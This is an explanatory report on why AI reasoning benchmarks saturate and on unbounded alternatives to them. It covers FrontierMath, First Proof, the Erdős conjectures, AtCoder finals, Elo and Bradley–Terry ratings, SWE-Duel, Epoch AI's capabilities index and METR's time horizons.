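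New questions prevent a model from reciting old answers, but they don't stay hard for long. Claude Opus 5 got 90.8% on the ArXivMath questions from June papers, a few months after GPT-5.5 got 74% on a different set. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but adding new questions every month evidently doesn't keep scores down. The AIME shows this more clearly, because each year's paper is new and about as hard as the last.

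### New programming tasks

In programming, new problems also need good tests. LiveOIBench takes its tasks from recent informatics olympiads, along with the organisers' own test cases, the points for each subtask and the results of human contestants. The official tests make a wrong program as unlikely to pass as it was in the contest. LiveCodeBench Pro also keeps adding contest problems, but this doesn't fix the weak public tests that Gabor found there.

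Partial credit is most useful for distinguishing models when tasks are hard. Suppose two models attempt six tasks worth 100 points each, and one gets 60 points on every task while the other gets 20. If only complete solutions counted, both would score zero, but with subtask points they score 360 and 120. Partial credit can't distinguish models that solve everything, because they get full marks under either rule.

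Testers can use contestants' results to convert a model's points into a rank, which is easier to compare between contests. At the IOI, for example, 400 points would have won a gold medal in 2026 but not in 2025. But ranks saturate too, because a model that has beaten every contestant can't rise any further, even if its score improves from 535 points to 600.

### FrontierMath's tiers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath has much harder problems, though the people who wrote them know the answers. It appeared in November 2024, when models were close to saturating GSM8K and MATH. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, the 300 original problems fall into three tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as an olympiad or a difficult undergraduate exam, though it may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at the level of an advanced graduate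 student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early PhD. Terence Tao found some of the research-level problems extremely difficult and thought Tier 3 might be beyond AI for several years.

Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author spent a few weeks on a question in their own field and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program can check.

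A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns the result. Epoch AI lets the model run code while it works and use up to a million tokens per problem, counting both input and output. At 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit whatever answer it has. Only 12 of the 338 problems left after the audit are public.

### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI commissioned the 300 original FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and launched the benchmark without mentioning it. Around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, Epoch AI disclosed the funding but not what OpenAI could see. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know the details. Epoch AI later set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and conceded that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. OpenAI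 had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the statements.

OpenAI could use this access to train its models, or just to choose between versions of them, and no other developer can do the same. OpenAI's published scores also differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems (180 from an early version, where Epoch AI used 290).

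Comparing results on the shared and held-out problems gave no clear sign of an unfair advantage. Rivals have also done well without access. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores on both parts of the benchmark in June 2026.

### From 2% to full marks

The table gives the leading scores since the launch. The rows up to March 2026 use the old version, from before the audit of faulty answer keys, so they understate what the models could do.

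| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | Under 2% | |
| July 2025 | Best model at launch of Tier 4 | | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | | 100% |

The 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure, and the 100% comes from LLM Reference, which copies Epoch AI's data. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means Astra missed one. In the same month, Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and 量子位 reported that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated. Epoch AI had once said on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

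That declaration was made because at least one model had solved each problem. A benchmark can meet that test while its scores still distinguish the top models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34 of the 41 problems (83.0%) and Astra solved 40. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so Tier 4 could still just separate the two. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 or 37, depending on the report, which is too close to Astra's score to tell them apart.

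Some early successes owed a lot to the answer format, which doesn't require a proof. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by Jay Pantone, a combinatorics researcher, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had solved. Their answers were valid, but they used numerical shortcuts that he hadn't intended. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and he said that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Both kinds of solution earn the same point. Skipping the proof can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Another author thought that models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible but false assumption, and that they might have discovered the error by trying to prove it.

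Another set like Tier 4 might last roughly a year. About 62% of the original Tier 4 problems were sound, so a score of 5% in July 2025 meant that the best model could solve roughly 8% of the sound ones. Going from 8% to 40 out of 41 is a rise of 6.1 logits in 14 months, or 0.44 a month. If models kept improving at that rate, the best score on a new set would rise from 5% to 50% in about seven months and to 95% in a little over 13. This estimate is rough, because the second figure would be 15 months if Astra had missed two problems instead of one, and a set with a wider spread of difficulty would last longer.

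Thirteen months is a short time given the work involved. If each problem took its author three weeks, 50 problems would take nearly three years of researchers' time, before any checking. The authors also have to be able to solve the problems they set. As models approach the problem writers' level, fewer problems are hard for a model and still have a known answer.

### Unpublished research

First Proof takes its problems from mathematicians' own unpublished work, so nobody has to invent them. In its third round in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers then spent two days grading the anonymised answers. Wrong answers could now lose points, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by guessing.

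ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that runs on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance, so it is hard to say whether spending the extra $1,852 improved correctness. But ProofCouncil cited earlier work adequately in seven solutions, compared with four for Astra alone.

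A system built on Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the ten problems, with major errors in every answer it submitted. If it had been as good as Astra, a split of seven to none would have been very unlikely (0.3% by Fisher's test). Kimi K3 had scored 42 points in one unofficial test on the 2026 IMO and 35 in another, so these ten well-chosen problems separated it from Astra much more clearly than the olympiad had.

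But some system solved each of the ten problems, so by the next round this test may also be close to its ceiling.

### Open problems that a program can check

Unsolved problems can be harder than anything people have solved, but they have no answer key. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One item was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid with 668 rows, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but there are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search.

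The benchmark started in January 2026 with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and three others, including Thomas Bloom and Daniel Litt, judge how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four levels of importance. Even a problem at the lowest level, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution at the highest level, "breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

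For the pilot, the mathematicians also guessed how long the best-suited person would need for an even chance of solving each problem. The shortest guess was a few weeks and the longest was three to ten years. Epoch AI reports that many of the mathematicians thought their guesses might be no better than noise. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve easier versions of the problems, which had known answers. On the real problems, they sometimes identified the problem as open and stopped trying to solve it.

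The first success came within months. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI proved a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed several times to prove. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. In July, Epoch AI dropped the problem because it had decided that the problem wasn't notable enough. The conjecture was only seven years old, so it would have failed the ten-year rule anyway.

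Two solutions in August were harder to dismiss. One was the Hadamard matrix, which an Anthropic researcher credited to three people and Claude. The other was a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have exactly the symmetries in an exceptional set called the Mathieu group M₂₃. In January, Epoch AI had used this problem as its example of a "major advance".

Epoch AI first recorded the M₂₃ solution as human work, because one of its authors said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. In a simple count of human and AI solutions, these should now be counted as AI's. A chart of AI progress on the benchmark could therefore rise because of a change in labelling. The change is still reasonable, since the old rule credited AI only when it had worked alone.

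The checking programs have caused trouble too. Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. One of them, January's example of a "breakthrough", was to find an algorithm to recognise knots that a single crossing change can untie. Epoch AI removed a third problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. It guesses that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution that the programs could accept, so failing one of those is not evidence of a model's ability either way.

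Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it, because later models could look up the answer. Models released at different times therefore attempt different sets of problems, so Epoch AI doesn't give them percentage scores. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, as intended, but it can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones the way benchmarks usually do.

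### Erdős problems with a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős does give each model a score. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and Bloom runs a website that collects them. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, he picked those he considered most difficult and interesting. He also required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures, written in Lean.

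A model can prove or disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures are fair tasks, which they often aren't in Open Problems. It gets one attempt at each, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program, Comparator, checks that the model has proved exactly the original statement and added no assumptions. Bloom has since reviewed the statements that AI translated into Lean, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so a mistranslation is less likely than at launch.

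In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 40 of 41 problems on Tier 4, solved two of the conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

A third case is Erdős's first problem, from 1931, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is an example, and 3, 5, 6, 7 is a slightly better one because its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough. The proof cost $405, which was over the budget, so it didn't count towards the score.

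The testers learned that cost only afterwards, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. They metered it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. If OpenAI had priced Astra 26% lower, the same proof would have counted and the score would have been 4%. A budget in dollars is sensible for someone who has to pay, but it makes the score depend partly on a company's prices.

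Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved five conjectures at least once. It solved two of them on every attempt (six attempts for one and four for the other), Erdős's first problem on two attempts out of four, and the other two on one out of three. But all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. If the average chance of success had been 1.7% or more, 172 straight failures would have happened less than one time in twenty. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, so repeating them was an expensive way to find more solutions.

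### Stuck at zero, then a jump

Scores near zero, like scores near 100%, hide differences between models. In the main run, Astra had two successes and its rivals had none. If Astra and one of its rivals were equally good, and the two successes were split between them by chance, both would go to the same model half the time. The repeated successes show that Astra can solve those two conjectures, but the other models had only one try each, which isn't enough to show that they can't.

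A model can also do a lot of mathematics and still score zero. It may have a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines formalised a known theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A proof that reduces a conjecture to a famous open problem also scores zero, though mathematicians would value it highly.

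On 6 October OpenAI published the large collection of results that it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and by the end of the month people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI credits OpenAI's release with many of these. The 17 solutions aren't a benchmark score, because outsiders had no fixed budget and could try as often as they liked. Still, a quarter of the benchmark was solved in two months, and the four scores of 0% gave no indication that this would happen.

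A single advance could also settle several of the conjectures at once. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different. Bloom concedes that one insight might settle all seven, though he would be surprised. That would add ten percentage points to a score. Another three give 5, 6 and 7 respectively as the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour, so proving one would settle the other two.

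Bloom had criticised using his website to measure AI progress. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. Some had already been solved. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as unsolved. His selection reduces this risk, because most of the 68 have had decades of attention, but nobody can be sure how hard a problem is until someone solves it.

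Later models may have the proofs of solved conjectures in their training data, so Epoch AI plans to drop the affected conjectures and compare models on the rest, which will tend to be the hardest. A new model that could solve ten of the 17 solved conjectures by itself and none of the other 51 should score 15%, but it would score zero once the 17 were dropped.

### What a new benchmark has to give up

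In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features of the classic ones: they use only text, their tasks are short, their answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than AI on them. The argument is sound if AI already matches the experts on short text problems that a program can grade, because then no problem has all four features. The table applies this argument to some of the benchmarks above.

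| Benchmark | Text only | Short tasks | Easy to grade | Experts do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kangaroo 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| BrokenArXiv | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not measured |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No longer |
| First Proof, third round | Yes | No | No | Slightly |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of these benchmarks clearly has all four features. When Burnham wrote, GPT-5.4 Pro had failed most of Tier 4, and the people who wrote its problems could solve their own, but the tasks aren't short, because a specialist needs hours or days for each one.

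BrokenArXiv comes closest to a counterexample to Burnham's claim. Its items are short texts, a language model can judge the replies, and GPT-5.5 failed 28% of the items. A mathematician who knew the field might be better at spotting false statements, but *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't report a human score, so it isn't clear whether experts still outperform the model. If they do, Burnham's claim is too strong, at least for tests of whether a model refuses when it should, though it seems right for tests of problem-solving.

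Giving up a feature creates a different problem in each case. First Proof gave up easy grading, so it needed thirty experts for two days to mark five systems, and it will need them again for the next batch. FrontierMath Erdős gave up the human reference point, so nobody could say beforehand whether 3% was a good score. Tier 4 gave up short tasks, and its authors had to spend weeks of work on each problem.

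Giving up a feature doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last, either. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, and the best score on the game-like ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 79% between July and November 2026.

A benchmark can also meet Burnham's condition and be worthless. A tester could multiply two very large prime numbers and ask models to find the factors. The problem is short and pure text, and a program can check the answer with one multiplication. With large enough primes, no expert can solve it and no model is likely to, so the benchmark would never saturate. Every model would score zero, even one that could prove all 68 of Bloom's conjectures.

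## Replacing the scale with one that has no fixed maximum

FrontierMath Tier 4 scores went from about 5% to full marks in 14 months, and scores on any other fixed set of problems will also stop rising once models can solve all of them. Some testers have therefore changed the scale as well as the problems, using measures with no upper limit, such as chess ratings or the length of a programming job.

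### Optimisation contests

In an optimisation contest, such as AtCoder's heuristic final, a better solution scores more and nobody expects to find the best one. Suppose the task is to plan a delivery route through 1,000 addresses. If one program finds an 812 km route and another finds an 805 km route, the second scores higher, even if both have beaten every human entrant. Stronger programs can keep scoring higher until one finds the shortest possible route.

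In the 2025 final, an OpenAI model competed for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists and without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, but Psyho overtook it near the end and it came second.

OpenAI won the 2026 final easily. The organisers had picked a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), and the contest lasted two days. Under AtCoder's rules, entrants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and could not submit overnight. The final ranking counted only each entrant's last valid program and tested it on fresh inputs, which would have exposed a program that worked well only on the earlier ones.

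The size of the win is hard to judge. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match OpenAI's score, but stressed that this was difficult to predict. The points can't be used to measure it because their significance depends on the problem. A 1% shorter route might take an afternoon's work on one map and be impossible on another, so subtracting the 2025 result from the 2026 one doesn't show how much AI improved. Each final also has only one problem, so the result depends partly on how well that problem happens to suit the system.

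The scale still has a maximum, although usually nobody knows where it is. If a mathematician could prove that no route is shorter than 800 km, an 805 km route would be within 0.7% of the best, and even a far stronger program could improve on it very little. Without such a proof, a tester who sees several programs score around 805 km can't tell whether the problem is saturated or progress has stalled with better routes still to be found.

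The Japanese company Sakana AI has turned such problems into a benchmark, ALE-Bench, and used it to develop an agent that enters live contests. Its paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in an AtCoder contest in May 2025. Sakana AI says the agent later won another contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing. Ranks like these are easier to understand than points, but they have a fixed maximum, which is first place.

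### Ratings from head-to-head results

A rating system compares players with one another instead of with a fixed set of problems. In the Elo system, which chess made famous, a player whose rating is d points above an opponent's has an expected result of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. After each game, the system adds K(S − E) to the player's rating, where S is the actual result and K sets how fast ratings move. A favourite therefore gains little by winning and loses a lot by losing.

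The contest site Codeforces applies the same idea to contests with thousands of entrants. It calculates each entrant's expected place from the chance that each other entrant will finish ahead. An entrant who places higher than expected gains rating points.

The rating of a player who never loses can't be determined. Suppose a model wins all 20 of its games against opponents rated 3,500. The table shows how likely that record would be for different values of the model's true rating.

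| Model's true rating | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 3,900 | 90.9% | 15% |
| 4,300 | 99.0% | 82% |
| 4,700 | 99.9% | 98% |

The model won every game, and a higher rating always makes that record more likely, so no finite rating fits best. The results do give a lower bound, as a perfect score does on an ordinary test. With 95% confidence, the model wins at least 86% of such games, which puts its rating at 3,817 or more.

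The updating rule always produces a number, which hides this. With K set to 20, a model that starts level with its opponents and wins every game would be about 400 points ahead after 100 games and about 820 ahead after 1,000. Its ability hasn't changed, so most of the additional 420 or so points come from playing more games. A statistician can also get a finite rating by assuming beforehand that extreme ratings are unlikely, but that assumption then largely determines the rating.

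Human opponents can therefore no longer determine the ratings of the strongest contest systems, such as the one that won the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, so those systems have to play each other. On a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points in November and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). The 67-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons, but it does not show whether either model's scenes are any good.

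*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents set programming problems for one another. One agent adds a feature to a real piece of software and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without being told there is a bug, and wins if its revised version passes every test, including secret ones that expose the bug. The agents also swap roles. To rule out impossible tasks, the benchmark counts a bug only if a fresh session of the agent that wrote it can repair it under the same conditions.

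The tournament had 11 entrants, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. Minn and colleagues rated them with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo in different units (400 Elo points equal 2.3 of its units). GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, came first with 2.82. A rating for Claude Opus 4.8 would mean little without the name of the software. It came second with 2.46 in a simple program called mini-swe-agent, but only eighth, with −1.41, in Anthropic's own Claude Code. It reviewed code almost equally well in both. The difference was in setting problems, where it won 27.3% of turns in mini-swe-agent and 7.3% in Claude Code.

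Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with −4.55 after four losses and a draw. Taken literally, its rating implies odds of nearly 1,600 to 1 against beating the leader, which is far more than five matches can establish. If it had lost all five matches, its rating would have had no lower limit, by the reverse of the argument for the undefeated player.

The problems in SWE-Duel can get harder as the agents improve, unlike those in a fixed benchmark. Minn and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Within one family of models, bugs from the newest version defeated a fixed reviewer 42.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for older versions. However, an agent can't set a problem harder than it can solve itself, and GPT-5.5 in Codex already won 148 of its 150 turns as reviewer. If two agents repaired all of each other's bugs, every match between them would be a draw, and an unlimited rating scale wouldn't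 help to separate them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines scores from many ordinary benchmarks. It builds on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. Under the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

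1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where the slope α determines how sharply the score rises with capability. This is the logistic model from educational testing again, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can behave differently. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

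The index can continue past the ceiling of any one test because some models take more than one test. Suppose an old test has difficulty 130 and slope 0.15, and four models take both it and a harder new test whose difficulty and slope are unknown.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81.8% | 18.2% | 140 |
| Q | 90.5% | 32.1% | 145 |
| R | 98.9% | 81.8% | 160 |
| S | 99.8% | 95.3% | 170 |

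The old test still measures P and Q well, giving capabilities of 140 and 145. On the new test, they score −1.5 and −0.75 logits. That is a rise of 0.75 logits over five points of capability, so the new test's slope is 0.15 logits per point. P is 1.5 logits below a score of 50%, which equals ten points of capability, so the new test's difficulty is 150. The testers can now use the new test to place R and S at 160 and 170, although the old test barely distinguishes them.

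If one wrong answer in the old test's key lowers S's score by a percentage point, the capability estimated from that test alone drops from 170 to 159. Losing a point on the new test lowers the estimate from that test by only 1.3. Epoch AI's statistical model allows for the flattening of the curve, so it doesn't treat the two scores equally. If both tests were equally noisy, the new one would count about 18 times as much as the old one in the estimate for S, while the two would count equally in the estimate for P.

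In practice Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and the links run through many models and benchmarks. An error in a link carries over to every estimate above it. If P and Q had seen leaked problems from the old test, their estimated capabilities would be too high, and so would the estimated difficulty of the new test and the estimated capabilities of R and S.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so values can shift even for models with no new scores. In September, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, then the leader, 166. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave it 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the following week. GPT-6 Astra's three extra points probably reflect new data rather than a better model. Subtracting its September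 figure from Fable 5.2's 174 would overstate Fable 5.2's lead by more than half.

The ECI has no maximum, but a model can be too strong for Epoch AI to place on it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as allowing for guessing. S has no such score in the table, so it would need scores in that range on four harder tests. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is also too high to count towards the four it needs. Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, because the probability distribution it uses for scores can't produce exactly 100%. If a new model got full marks on every available benchmark, the results would give a lower limit for its capability but no estimate of how far above that limit it was.

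### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures models against the time skilled people need for a task. Psyho's guess about the AtCoder final used much the same unit. METR mostly uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals to try each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.

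METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, 2^(a/b). For example, if b is 0.69, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a horizon of eight hours then succeeds on 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is two hours.

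The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people or programs could do them at once.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A percentage score could not show such a rise on one scale. People who don't follow benchmarks can also understand what a 27-hour job is.

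### Why long horizons are hard to measure

A scale measured in time has no fixed maximum, but METR's tasks limit how high it can measure reliably. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task suite was nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at METR's November rate. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using.

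Such uncertainty can arise when a suite has too few long tasks to separate strong models. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and b is again 0.69. A model with a horizon of 32 hours solves 67% of them, and one with a horizon of 64 hours solves 80%. With ten such tasks, the expected gap is between one and two successes, or about 0.7 standard errors. The suite would need over 80 of these tasks for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, and shorter tasks separate the models even less. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting value of a and the model's horizon would both be infinite, like the rating of the undefeated player.

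The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. If four professionals each spent 27 hours on each of 50 tasks, the total would be 5,400 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and failed attempts wouldn't give a completion time. METR has often had to rely on estimates instead, and had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the suite's 228 tasks lacked valid measurements.

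These estimates affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

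Even the direction of the error is uncertain. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But in a March research note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the human times might reduce the longest horizons by about 30%, and couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The trend could also be biased if METR tends to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the times for the longest tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

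Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of time are also not always equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with the time it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model could therefore raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 with little improvement, but needed much more to raise it another tenfold, to five hours. This casts doubt on some of the early growth in METR's chart more than on the recent growth, since current horizons are far longer. But few of the tasks in the analysis took many hours, so we can't tell from it whether difficulty keeps rising steadily at the length of current horizons.

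Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so METR has added more open-ended tasks that people have to judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but they bring back the cost and disagreement of human grading, which METR had avoided by using tasks that a program can score.

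### What one number leaves out

A single number averages over different kinds of work, so a programmer who chooses a model by its general score may pick the one that scores lower on programming. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI, but Barry and Lee put Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone.

Astra scored a then-record 170 on the Math-ECI, Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics. Epoch AI calculates it from the mathematics benchmarks in the general index and puts it on the same scale, so Astra did as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 170. The Math-ECI needs fresh problems too, because a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two mathematics benchmarks to get one, and the AIME can't be one of them for the leading models. Specialised systems may get a low general ECI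 despite being excellent in their own field.

The results behind METR's horizon are similarly uneven among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that a user can get any two-hour task done by trying twice. Knowing which third a task belongs to is more useful, but the horizon doesn't include that information.

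METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but horizon lengths differed greatly between fields, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its main tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and clear tests of success. The professionals whose completion times are used to measure task length know as little about the background as a new employee would.

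The gap between tidy tasks and real work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference could come from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured those horizons, or from employees giving AI harder tasks than METR does. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of office work.

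The same caution applies to the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
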